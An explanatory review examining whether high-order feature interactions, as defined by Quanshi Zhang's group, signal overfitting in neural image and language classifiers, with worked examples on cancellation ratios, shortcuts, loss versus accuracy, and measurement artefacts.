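# Whether high-order feature interactions in neural classifiers indicate overfitting

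## What feature interactions and overfitting are, and what is claimed about them

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "leopard" or "automobile". It learns from labelled training pictures, and its makers test it on pictures they kept out of training. A high test score shows that most of its answers are right, but not what in the pictures those answers are based on. A classifier can be right for reasons that will fail on new pictures, because it has fitted accidents of the training sample or because some incidental mark happens to appear with the class in every picture collected.

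Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed a way to look for such reasons. The group rewrites a network's output on one picture as a sum of effects, each belonging to a set of image parts, and reports that effects involving many parts at once appear as the network overfits. If so, the structure of these effects might reveal an unsound classifier even when its accuracy looks good. Most of the direct evidence comes from this group, and much of it has appeared only in preprints. The core mathematics has passed peer review. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) presented it at a major machine-learning conference in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, where they counted more than fifteen earlier papers by the group in the same line.

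### From masked pictures to interactions

The method first divides a picture into n parts, usually square patches. The researcher masks some of them by replacing each with a fixed baseline value (such as the average colour) to represent its absence, then runs the network and records its output. The researcher must repeat this for all 2^n combinations of visible and masked parts. The recorded output, v, is the log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds mean a higher one.

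Write x_T for the picture with only the parts in the set T visible. The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula comes from game theory, where it bears the name of John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963. It isolates what a group achieves jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups already explain.

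Two patches are enough to see it work. Suppose a picture of a cat has one patch with an ear and one with an eye, and the network gives these (invented) outputs:

| Visible patches | Log-odds of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 12% |
| ear only | −1 | 27% |
| eye only | 0 | 50% |
| ear and eye | 3 | 95% |

For the ear alone, the formula has two terms and gives I(ear) = −1 − (−2) = 1. Similarly, I(eye) = 0 − (−2) = 2. For the pair, it has four terms and gives I(ear, eye) = 3 − (−1) − 0 + (−2) = 2. Unmasking both patches therefore raises the log-odds by 5, of which 3 come from the patches' individual effects and 2 appear only when both are visible. If the output with both visible were 0.5 instead of 3, the joint effect would be −0.5. A negative value arises, for example, when two patches carry some of the same information and adding their individual effects counts it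 twice.

For three parts, the formula takes the output with all three visible, subtracts the output for each pair, adds back the output for each single part, and subtracts the output for the fully masked picture. For ten parts, it adds 512 outputs and subtracts another 512, which makes the effects of large sets sensitive to small disturbances.

In practice nobody does this for every patch of a picture, because even a 5 × 5 grid would need some 33.5 million masked versions. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, a study of deleting parameters from a trained network, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) laid an 8 × 8 grid over small pictures and a 7 × 7 grid over larger ones, but used only the ten patches to which a separate attribution method gave the most weight. They masked these patches in the output of an early layer, not in the pixels. In *Mathematical Principles and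 Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) chose ten blocks by how strongly an early layer responded there. They kept the rest of the picture visible throughout, so their interactions describe the ten chosen blocks against an intact background.

The effects described so far are AND interactions, which count only when every part in the set is visible. The group also uses OR interactions, which count when at least one part is visible. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, illustrate the difference with sentences, where words take the place of patches. In "It is raining cats and dogs!" the last four words mean heavy rain only together, and masking any one of them removes the effect. In a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, either word is enough to push the verdict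 towards the negative. The OR formula differs from the AND formula in that it uses pictures with the parts in T masked and all the others visible, and it reverses the overall sign.

When both AND and OR interactions are used, the researcher has to split the output v into a part explained by each kind, and the network does not determine the split. The usual rule picks the split that makes the total size of all effects smallest, on the ground that the simplest explanation is the most faithful. Different splits can tie under this rule. In the cat example, the AND effects of 1, 2 and 2 have a total size of 5. An OR effect of 1 for the pair, an AND effect of 1 for the eye and an AND effect of 3 for the pair reproduce the same four outputs and also have a total size of 5.

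Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a real network. They extracted interactions twice from one trained language model, BERT, on the same sentence, using a different starting point each time and keeping the 100 strongest interactions of each kind. Only 21% of the interactions matched. To address this, they extract interactions from several networks together and favour those that the networks share. Li and colleagues do the same when they compare networks. This makes the lists more stable, but they then depend partly on which networks the researcher chose to compare.

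The order of an interaction is the number of parts in its set. The ear alone has order 1, and the ear and eye together have order 2. There is no agreed line between low and high orders. Li and colleagues count orders 1 to 3 as low and everything from 4 upwards as high, while other papers speak of low, medium and high orders. "Order" also has a second meaning in the wider literature. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several measures, including *multi-order interaction*, which measures the interaction between two parts. Its order is the number of other parts visible around the pair, so a high order in this sense can describe two patches that work together when the rest of the image is visible.

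### Exact matching

Add up the right interactions and the network's output comes back exactly. For any set S of visible parts,

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S,

where x_∅ is the fully masked picture. In the cat example, −2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 3. The equation holds for all 2^n masked versions at once, and Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for AND and OR interactions together, whatever split the researcher chooses.

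Ren and colleagues prove the match by substituting the definition of I(T) into the sum and collecting terms. The output for each subset L of S then appears once for every set T between L and S, with alternating signs. These signs add up to (1 − 1)^(|S|−|L|), which is zero unless L is S, so only the output for S remains. The proof never uses the fact that v comes from a neural network, and it would hold equally for a table of 2^n random numbers. It converts 2^n outputs into 2^n effects, a change of coordinates that neither loses nor adds information. Ren and colleagues also note that no other assignment of AND effects matches every output, so the AND decomposition on its own is unique. But it is still only a rewriting of the function, so the exact match gives no evidence that the network computes anything corresponding to the individual interactions on its way to an answer.

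### Sparsity

What could make the decomposition more than bookkeeping is a separate result, that a handful of interactions does nearly all the work. Ren and colleagues prove that the number of sizeable AND interactions stays small when a network meets three conditions:

- No interaction has an order above some limit M.
- The average output over all masked versions with m visible parts rises, or at least does not fall, as m rises.
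- That average does not collapse when parts go missing. If it stands at some height above the fully masked picture with m parts visible, then with a smaller number m′ it keeps at least a share (m′/m)^p of that height, for some constant p.

They estimated p at roughly 0.9 to 1.5 on three language models. If half of the parts are masked, at least 50% of the average output remains when p is 1, and at least 35% when p is 1.5.

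Under these conditions, the number of sizeable interactions of a given order grows no faster than roughly a power of n, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially. The theorem guarantees less when the interactions of an order cancel more, because the bound divides by the share of the effects left after positive and negative ones cancel. In tests with ten words as input parts, and therefore 1,024 possible sets, the three language models had about 30 to 50 sizeable interactions on average, well below the calculated bounds of about 180 to 290. Between 84% and 90% of the sentences met the condition that the average output rises. The remaining sentences also had few interactions, though more than the others.

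Ren and colleagues defend the limit M by saying that an interaction among, say, 100 parts is "usually considered as an over-fitted pattern", which networks do not commonly learn. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a later paper on fine-tuning language models, repeats this defence in nearly the same words. For extremely high orders, a premise of the 2024 theorem is therefore close to the overfitting claim itself, so one cannot cite the theorem in support of that claim.

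Zhang and colleagues have since restated the theory without that premise. They still require the average output to rise with the number of visible parts, and they also limit how much the gain from one more visible part can change from step to step. Their bound, too, divides by the share that survives cancellation within each order. That share averaged 0.247 in convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. A picture with this value gets a bound about four times as high as it would without cancellation.

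Li and colleagues report about 50 to 150 interactions per input. Zhang and colleagues report averages between 10.2 and 79.1 across image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, out of about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects for ten parts. Such counts depend on the threshold for a "salient" effect, which Ren and colleagues set at 5% of the strongest effect in the picture or sentence, and Zhang and colleagues at 2% of the average difference in output between the full and the fully masked input. The extraction method also minimises the total effect, which favours short lists. These choices less easily explain how closely a few interactions fit the outputs. With only the 100 strongest interactions, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the outputs on all masked versions with a coefficient of determination of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. If the outputs were random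 numbers, no split between AND and OR effects would allow such a fit. Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function that a few interactions cannot reproduce, including outputs with random noise and tasks that depend on every part of the input, such as telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

The group has drawn strong conclusions from sparsity. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, treat a small set of interactions as the primitive patterns a network uses to reason about an input. Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, discuss whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation of networks. In the 2026 statement of the theory, Zhang and colleagues are more careful, granting that AND and OR interactions are only one possible representation and that the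 explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. That view seems safer. A short, accurate summary of how a network behaves under masking can be useful, and can carry information about overfitting, without describing the network's internal workings.

### Overfitting, the generalisation gap and shortcuts

A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold for new data from the same source. Researchers usually detect this by measuring the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on test data minus the average loss on training data. The loss on a picture is a penalty for a poor prediction, most often the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true class. Test accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of test pictures for which the network's top choice is correct.

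Accuracy and the loss gap can disagree about overfitting. For example, a network might give the true class a probability of 99% on every training picture and 60% on every test picture. Its accuracy would be perfect on both sets, but its loss would be 0.01 on the training set and 0.51 on the test set, a gap of 0.50. The network would show considerable overfitting by the loss gap and none by accuracy. Any claim that high-order interactions go with overfitting therefore has to include the measure of overfitting used.

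A model can also be right for a bad reason by using a shortcut, which neither measure may detect. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a dataset, including its test set, but fails when the data's incidental correlations change. *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical image classifiers, describes a clear case. One model's evidence for the class "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50 against 150 for the other classes. For the typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covered 23% of the area. When the researchers overwrote the border with each picture's own mean value, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and accuracy over all classes fell from 62% to 47%. After they trimmed the edges and retrained the model, this time also using random crops, the border's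 share of the leopard evidence dropped to 17%, and the evidence moved to the body and legs.

The dark edge was in both the training and test pictures. A model that relies on it does better on both, so the shortcut by itself doesn't create a gap between the two losses. Only pictures without the edge exposed the shortcut. A small generalisation gap is evidence only that the network will do well on more data of the same kind, with the same accidental features.

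A shortcut can also be simple. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on how networks recover from false associations, in which a faint marker of 4 × 4 pixels was added to the lower right corner of automobile pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the labels were left unchanged. The marker carries no information about what a car is. It would fill exactly one patch of the 8 × 8 grid that Li and colleagues laid over pictures from the same collection, so a network could exploit it through an interaction of order 1, the simplest kind.

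### The claim, and three ways to read it

In February 2025, researchers in Quanshi Zhang's group called high-order interactions "a typical sign of overfitting". Li and colleagues liken these interactions to noise and add that about half raise the score of the true class and half lower it, so they largely cancel out. The cancellation ratio measures how much they do so, from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation). The word "sign" can be used to make claims of very different strength, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

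The mildest claim is that high-order interactions accompany overfitting on average, growing stronger across many inputs when overfitting sets in during training and recurring less often on new data. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN*, write that most of the interactions that generalise are of low order. They cite earlier work by the group in which networks mainly learned medium- and high-order interactions once overfitting had begun. Zhang and colleagues speak of "a strong association" in their 2026 paper. They call an interaction generalisable if it also appears, with the same sign, in a reference network that they trained on the data held out for testing. In an image classifier, more than 70% of the strength of first-order interactions passed this check, compared with 32.75% at order 6. A claim about averages allows exceptions, but the pattern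 has to recur across datasets, architectures and, ideally, research groups.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, go further and conclude that the learning of non-generalisable interactions is the "direct cause" of the gap between training and test loss. Their evidence includes curves that track the number of interactions and their average power to generalise during training, and they use these two quantities to explain how the loss gap changes. Part of this claim is nearly true by definition, because the output is a sum of interactions and the loss is a function of the output, so anything that opens a gap between the losses must appear somewhere among the interactions. The substantive claim is that the network would generalise better if one suppressed these interactions during training and changed nothing else. Testing this requires an intervention, because curves that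 move together don't show that one quantity causes the other.

The causal claim is also about interactions that fail to generalise, which are not necessarily high-order. According to Cheng and colleagues, these are mostly of medium order, with far fewer of very low or very high order. So even if the claim were proven, it would apply to high-order interactions only when they fail to generalise.

The claim is of most practical interest as a way to diagnose a single trained network. Someone would measure the network's interactions, find a large high-order share, and conclude that it has overfitted. An average tendency is not enough to support that conclusion. The diagnosis also needs a threshold fixed in advance and a record of how often it flags networks that have not overfitted and misses those that have. In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, about a third of the sixth-order strength recurred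 in the reference network and some of the first-order strength did not, which suggests that order alone would be an imprecise test.

Shortcuts make the diagnosis even harder. If the leopard photographs in the test set also have a dark edge, a reference network trained on that set can learn the edge as easily as the first network did. The interaction that encodes the edge would then appear in both networks with the same sign and count as generalisable. If the edge lies within a single patch, the interaction would also count as low-order.

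## How cancelling interactions can lie behind a correct answer

Whether a classifier gets a picture right depends only on which class scores highest. With two classes, it is right whenever the log-odds of the true class are above zero, whether they are 0.1 or 10. With more classes, it can be right even when the log-odds are negative. Among ten classes, for example, the true class can score highest with a probability of only 20% (log-odds of −1.4) if the other nine share the remaining 80% evenly. The invented examples below have two classes and log-odds of 0 for the fully masked picture, so the output is the sum of all the interactions.

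Many different sets of interactions add up to the same sum. Ten patches have 1,023 possible AND effects, and the output on the whole picture determines only their total. The individual effects show up only in the outputs on partly masked pictures, which an accuracy test never includes. Suppose patches A, B, C and D have a joint effect of +3, and patches A, B, C and E have one of −3. These effects cancel on the whole picture, but if something hides patch E, only the +3 effect remains.

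*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), another study from the Shanghai group, describes correct answers of this kind in language models. In one legal case, Andy chases someone with an axe and causes a slight injury, while Bob hits someone with a shovel and causes a death. The model correctly gives Andy's judgment as "Assault". Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked the phrases relevant to each judgment, and the researchers used these marks to divide the model's score into reliable and unreliable effects. They judged over half of the interactions unreasonable or incorrect, and found many positive and negative effects that offset each other.

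The size of that share depends partly on the marking rule, which counts an AND interaction as unreliable if it contains even one phrase about the wrong person. In Andy's case, four of the ten phrases are about Bob, so only 6 of the 252 possible sets of five phrases could count as reliable, and no set of seven or more could. The study therefore shows that a correct answer can rest on a doubtful mixture of effects, but it gives no evidence that high-order effects are worse than low-order ones.

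### The cancellation ratio

The cancellation ratio puts a number on how much the effects offset each other:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|

The ratio is found by dividing the size of the net effect by the total size of the effects regardless of sign, then subtracting the result from 1. For example, the low-order effects on a picture might all be positive and add up to 4.6, while the high-order effects add 20 and subtract 20. The net effect is 4.6, which gives the true class a probability of about 0.99. The total size is 44.6, so the ratio is 1 − 4.6/44.6, or about 0.90. A second network with the same low-order effects and no high-order ones would give the same answer with the same confidence, but its ratio would be 0.

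The ratio also depends on which effects are included. In this example, it is 1 for the high-order effects alone. Li and colleagues compute it only for the interactions that disappear when they delete parameters from a network, and report 0.96 at a stage where accuracy has barely changed. Because the ratio discards scale, it does not show how far the cancelled effects could move an answer. A ratio of 0.96 leaves a net effect of 4% of the total size. If the total size is 40, the net effect is 1.6, too little to overturn a margin of 4.6, but if the total is 200, the net effect is 8, which is enough to overturn it.

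High ratios are also normal in working networks. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of effects that survives cancellation averages 0.247 for convolutional networks and 0.376 for language models. They let effects cancel only within the same order and the same kind (AND or OR). Combining orders and kinds can add cancellation but never reduce it, so the ratio over all effects must average at least 0.75 for the image classifiers and 0.62 for the language models. On up to 13% of the pictures, a tenth or less survived, which means a ratio of 0.9 or higher, as in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues call this cancellation "limited", which fits their purpose because their bound on the number of interactions only requires that the surviving share not be close to zero. But a ratio of 0.75 or 0.9 cannot by itself be a warning sign if ordinary image classifiers often reach it.

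### When the balance fails

The two networks in the example give different outputs on a new picture if the high-order effects no longer cancel out. In the table, the low-order effects stay at 4.6 and the positive high-order effects at 20, while the negative ones grow. The last column gives the loss.

| Negative high-order effects | Total log-odds | Probability of the true class | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
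| −20 | 4.6 | 99% | right | 0.01 |
| −24 | 0.6 | 65% | right | 0.44 |
| −26 | −1.4 | 20% | wrong | 1.62 |

The answer changes once the negative effects grow by 23%. If the high-order effects had been +2 and −2, the negative ones would have had to more than triple to change the answer. When large effects cancel, a modest relative change on one side therefore causes a large change in the total.

That holds only if one side changes without the other. If both grow by 30%, to +26 and −26, the output stays the same. Whether the answer changes depends on the residue, which is the signed sum of all the high-order effects. Suppose the positive and negative sides each average 20 in size and vary from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 4. If they vary independently, the residue has a standard deviation of about 5.7 and, assuming a normal distribution, overturns the margin of 4.6 on about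 one picture in five. If their sizes have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation is only about 1.3 and the answer changes on about one picture in 7,000. The average cancellation ratio hardly distinguishes the two cases. It is roughly 0.87 in the first and 0.90 in the second, so the safer case has the higher ratio.

### Effects with random signs

Cheng and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compare such interactions to noise. Drawing on earlier work by the group, they describe the interactions that a network adds while overfitting as random noise on most training pictures, and say that these interactions serve to fit a very few hard ones. Taken literally, the comparison raises the question of how much harm such noise would do.

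Suppose there are m high-order effects of equal size a, and each is independently positive or negative with equal probability, with new signs drawn for each picture. Their sum, the residue, then averages zero and has a standard deviation of a√m. For 100 effects of size 0.4, the standard deviation is 4. By the normal approximation, the residue falls below −4.6, and so overturns the answer, on about one picture in eight. For 1,000 effects of size 0.04, the standard deviation is only about 1.3, and the residue overturns the answer on about one picture in 7,000.

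The total size of the effects is 40 in both networks. Spreading that total over more effects makes the network safer because, for effects of a given size, the total grows in proportion to their number while the typical residue grows only with the square root of that number. The cancellation ratio among the high-order effects is higher in the safe network, about 0.97 against 0.92, so ranking the two by this ratio would identify the wrong one as fragile.

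Measured lists of interactions look more like the fragile case, at least in length. They usually contain between 10 and 150 effects, partly because researchers drop the small ones. For example, if masking the whole input lowered the output by 4.6 on average, Zhang and colleagues' 2% cut-off would be 0.092, so they would keep an effect of 0.4 and drop one of 0.04.

It is harder to tell whether the signs are independent. Li and colleagues report an even split between positive and negative effects, which independent random signs would produce. The split would also be even if each set of patches kept its own sign from picture to picture, and then the residue would hardly vary. But interactions that share patches may well respond to the same change in the picture, and even a weak correlation between their signs removes most of the protection that comes from many effects cancelling. With a correlation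 of 0.01 between the signs of any two of the 1,000 small effects, the standard deviation of the residue rises from 1.3 to 4.2, and an error again occurs about one time in seven.

The risk depends on how much the residue left after cancellation varies between pictures, compared with the margin that the low-order effects provide. The amount cancelled is a poor guide to this risk. Measuring it would require computing the residue on many new pictures, because even a detailed list of effects from one picture can't show how much the residue varies.

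### Why loss can worsen while accuracy holds

In the table above, the step from −20 to −24 leaves the answer right but raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.44. For log-odds v, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−v)), which rises more when v falls than it drops when v rises by the same amount. Suppose the residue is +4 on half of the pictures and −4 on the other half, so that the total is 8.6 or 0.6. Every answer is still right and the average log-odds are still 4.6, but the average loss is 0.22, more than twenty times as high as without the residue. On a picture that already has a probability of 99%, a favourable residue can lower the loss by at most 0.01, while a residue of −4 raises it by 0.43. A varying residue therefore raises test loss well before it lowers accuracy. On the training pictures, the network can adjust its effects until they balance or favour the true class, so the training loss may stay low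 while the test loss rises.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* describes a pattern of this sort in small networks, comparing ones pushed towards low, middle or high orders during training with an ordinary one. The high-order networks' training loss fell almost to zero while their loss on held-out data rose steeply, yet all four kinds had close final test accuracies. In that paper, "order" means the number of other visible parts around a pair, so the result does not carry over directly to the cancelling effects discussed here. It does show that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in loss.

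Loss is a flawed detector because it can also rise when a network simply becomes overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, followed a 110-layer network through training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the share of wrong answers on the test pictures fell from 29% to 27%. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by becoming more confident, which also makes it more confident about its mistakes. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) adds that a network can raise its confidence by enlarging its weights, which magnifies its output scores.

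Such inflation requires no new interactions. If all log-odds triple, every interaction triples too, because each one is calculated by adding and subtracting outputs. The balance between orders and the cancellation ratio do not change. Suppose that 90 of 100 test pictures have log-odds of 4.6 and the other ten have −1.4. Tripling the outputs leaves accuracy at 90% but raises the average loss from 0.17 to 0.42. If test loss worsens while accuracy holds steady, the residue may be varying more, or the network may only have become more confident on all inputs.

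Temperature scaling can distinguish uniformly inflated output scores from the residue of cancelling interactions. It divides a network's output scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, and Guo and colleagues found that it was often the most effective way to correct the network's confidence. One constant can undo a uniform inflation, but it cannot remove a residue that helps on some images and hurts on others. Researchers should therefore apply temperature scaling and measure how much of a rise in test loss remains before attributing it to cancelling interactions.

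Test loss and the generalisation gap can also move in opposite directions. If training loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and test loss from 0.30 to 0.25, the gap doubles even though the network now makes better predictions on new images. *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a period of training in which test loss is still falling from a later one in which the gap keeps widening and test loss may rise.

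### What an average over the test set hides

These measures are usually averages over many pictures. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 test pictures have log-odds of 4.6, and the other ten have an unfavourable residue that lowers theirs to 0.6. Accuracy is 100% and the average loss is 0.014, although ten answers are close to failing. Both figures would be the same if no picture had such a residue and the probability of the true class were 98.6% instead of 99.0% on every picture, in which case no answer would be close to failing.

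Averaging the cancellation ratio over many inputs can hide the few on which it is high. If the ratio is 0.75 on 990 pictures and 0.99 on the other ten, the average is 0.752. Interactions that fail to generalise can likewise be specific to particular inputs. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call inputs that a network represents by such interactions "confusing samples". They find that the parameters of the network's lower layers largely determine which inputs these are.

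A few pictures can also inflate the average loss. One picture that the network gets wrong with log-odds of −20 has a loss of 20 and adds 0.02 to the average over 1,000 pictures, twice as much as the other 999 together if each has log-odds of 4.6. A rise in average test loss may therefore come from a handful of pictures while the typical one has not changed. The log-odds of the individual pictures, and the size of the residue on those with the smallest margins, would show whether the rise came from a few pictures or many.

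## How much of the cancellation comes from the method of measurement

Researchers calculate interactions from a network's outputs on masked pictures, and the calculation itself can produce large high-order effects that cancel one another. Researchers need to know how many of these effects would appear even without overfitting before treating them as evidence of it.

### Small irregularities grow with order

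An interaction among k patches combines 2^k outputs. Suppose each output has a part that follows some simple rule and a small irregular part, which varies from one masked version of the picture to the next in a way that no simple rule captures. The irregular part isn't random, since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same picture.

If these irregular parts are independent and each has standard deviation s, their variances add, whether the formula adds or subtracts the outputs. The irregular part of an order-k interaction then has standard deviation 2^(k/2) × s, which is 2s at order 2 and 32s at order 10.

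The table uses s = 0.01 and counts an effect as salient if its size exceeds 0.1. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold after rescaling the effects so that the strongest has size 1. The last column assumes a normal distribution.

| Order | Outputs combined | Standard deviation of the irregular part | Chance that it passes 0.1 on its own |
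|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | practically none |
| 4 | 16 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.16 | 53% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 75% |

With ten patches, about 140 of the 1,023 possible AND effects would pass the threshold through irregularity alone. Most of them would be at orders 5 to 8, where there are many possible sets.

These effects would also cancel almost perfectly. Exact matching holds for the irregular parts too, so the effects sum to the irregularity on the intact picture minus the irregularity on the fully masked one. That difference is typically about 0.01, while the effects have an expected total size of about 54, so their cancellation ratio is above 0.999. Slightly uneven outputs therefore also produce high order and near-complete cancellation, the two supposed signs of overfitting.

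The Shanghai group acknowledges the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the variance doubles with each additional input part, for both AND and OR effects, and call this sensitivity a "potential limitation" of the definition. Ren and colleagues derive the same growth in their paper on sparsity. In later papers on how interactions develop during training and on confusing samples, the group warns that a little noise in the output can considerably change the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones.

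Both derivations assume independent noise, and their result depends heavily on this. Suppose the irregular parts of two masked versions have correlation r if the versions differ in one patch, r² if they differ in two, and so on. The standard deviation at order k is then s × (2 − 2r)^(k/2). At order 10 this is about 10s if r is 0.2, and only 0.01s if r is 0.8. If r is 0.5, the irregular part has the same size at every order. So the growth is severe only if hiding one more patch changes the irregular part almost completely. Researchers could estimate this correlation from outputs they already have.

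Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, measured the stability of interactions by adding weak random noise to the pixels many times and dividing the average size of each interaction by its standard deviation. Stability fell as the order rose. The researchers found that the ratio of noise to signal in the patches was about the same at every order, and concluded that it did not explain the drop. But this check does not rule out an effect of the formula used to compute interactions. If pixel noise makes the outputs vary irregularly, the formula's alternating sum amplifies the variation more at high orders, even when the ratio of noise to signal is the same in every patch.

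The prompt study by Qin and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They asked language models multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), while the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. In their examples, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions reversed sign or changed considerably in size even though the model's answer stayed the same.

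High-order interactions were the most sensitive. Models were steadier when they were larger, fine-tuned or given worked examples in the prompt, but mainly because their low-order interactions became more stable. Qin and colleagues interpret the instability as a hidden weakness of the models, but an amplified irregularity that persists at high orders would produce a similar pattern. The study comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the sparsity paper by Ren and colleagues, so it is not clearly independent of the Shanghai Jiao Tong group.

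The formula stays the same during training, so it cannot by itself explain any growth in high-order effects. The outputs must also have changed. They may simply have become larger, which enlarges their irregularities in proportion and pushes more effects over any fixed threshold. Or the network may have become more jagged, which could well accompany overfitting. In that case high-order effects would be a useful sign of roughness, but it would be wrong to treat each one as a complicated pattern that the network had learned.

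### Simple rules with long descriptions

Cancellation can also appear when the outputs are regular. Suppose a network recognises the sky from any one of ten blue patches, so that its output is 1 if at least one patch is visible and 0 if all are masked. In AND terms, each single patch has an effect of +1. Each pair has an effect of −1, because its two single effects add up to 2 but the output is only 1. Each set of three has an effect of +1, because its single and pair effects add up to 0 but the output is still 1. The signs keep alternating in this way up to the full set of ten.

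The result is 1,023 effects of magnitude 1, 512 positive and 511 negative. They add up to 1, so the cancellation ratio is 1 − 1/1,023, or just over 0.999. Li and colleagues count effects of order 4 and above as high-order, which includes 848 of these. In OR terms, the rule is a single effect of +1 with no cancellation.

Ren and colleagues, who also use the sky as an example, suggest treating such a rule as one concept and removing it from the output, after which the remaining AND effects are likely to be sparse. But the order of an OR effect is also the number of patches in its set, so the sky rule still has order 10. Li and colleagues add together AND and OR effects of the same order. A network that can still recognise the sky with nine of the ten patches hidden would therefore gain high-order strength in their totals from one of its most robust rules.

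A gentler version of the sky rule is probably common in classifiers, since different parts of an object often carry overlapping evidence. Suppose each additional visible patch halves the remaining distance to an output of 1, so the output is 0.5 with one patch visible, 0.75 with two, and so on. In AND terms, the effects again alternate in sign and have a cancellation ratio of 0.98. In OR terms, there are 1,023 positive effects of 1/1,024 each, so nothing cancels. How many of these are salient depends on the threshold. A threshold of 5% of the strongest effect would keep all 1,023, but a threshold of 2% of the difference between the outputs on the intact and fully masked pictures would keep none.

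OR terms do not always reduce the cancellation. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of three patches, so its output is 1 if at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. In AND terms, single patches have no effect and each pair has an effect of +1. The set of three has an effect of −2, because the three pairs add up to 3 and the output must be 1. The absolute values of these effects add up to 5, and the ratio is 0.8. The OR formula gives the same numbers, because hiding at least two patches changes the output from 1 to 0, just as showing at least two changes it from 0 to 1.

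Mixing AND and OR effects doesn't lower the ratio either, since no mixture has a total size below 5. Some mixtures reach 5. For example, an effect of +1 for each single patch, together with an AND effect of −1 and an OR effect of −1 for all three patches, reproduces the vote. This version moves the strength at order 2 to order 1. The ratio stays at 0.8, but the distribution over orders depends on which of the tied descriptions the researcher obtains.

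### What the repairs mend and what they leave

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, proposed the usual remedy, which is to extract AND and OR effects together so that their total size is as small as possible. For example, Chen and colleagues give a toy function that is the sum of three AND rules and one OR rule. Representing it with both kinds of effect takes four effects of +1, with no cancellation. If only AND effects are allowed, it takes five effects of +1 and one of −1, and the ratio rises to 0.33.

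On the intact picture, all the effects must add up to the output minus the output on the fully masked picture, whatever the split between AND and OR. The cancellation ratio over all effects therefore depends only on their total size, which the penalty minimises. If the optimisation has reached its minimum, no other split could give a lower ratio, so a poor split cannot explain a high one. This argument does not extend to ratios over only some of the effects, such as the effects that disappear when Li and colleagues prune a network.

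Different splits can still tie for the lowest penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute the 21% overlap between their two extractions from one network to two local minima with similar losses. However, the penalty is a convex function of the split, so every local minimum is also a global one. The two extractions must therefore have reached tied solutions or stopped before the minimum. In either case, the individual effects, and possibly their orders, are less certain than their total.

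Researchers can also correct for irregular outputs by subtracting a small learned error from each output during extraction. The error is limited to a fixed share of the difference between the outputs on the intact and the fully masked picture. Li and Zhang suggest 5%, Cheng and colleagues use 4% in the layerwise study, and Chen and colleagues use 2%. If the two outputs differ by 4.6, these limits are 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09, and any of them would absorb irregularities of 0.01. Cheng and colleagues also tried 3% and 5% and obtained almost the same interactions.

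The extraction chooses the errors with the same penalty, so it removes whatever makes the list of effects longer and has no separate way to tell noise from structure. It can therefore remove high-order effects that the network really has, if they cancel so well that together they never move any output by more than the limit. Irregularities larger than the limit partly remain. High-order effects that survive are therefore harder to dismiss as tiny irregularities, but the amount of cancellation that remains depends partly on the limit.

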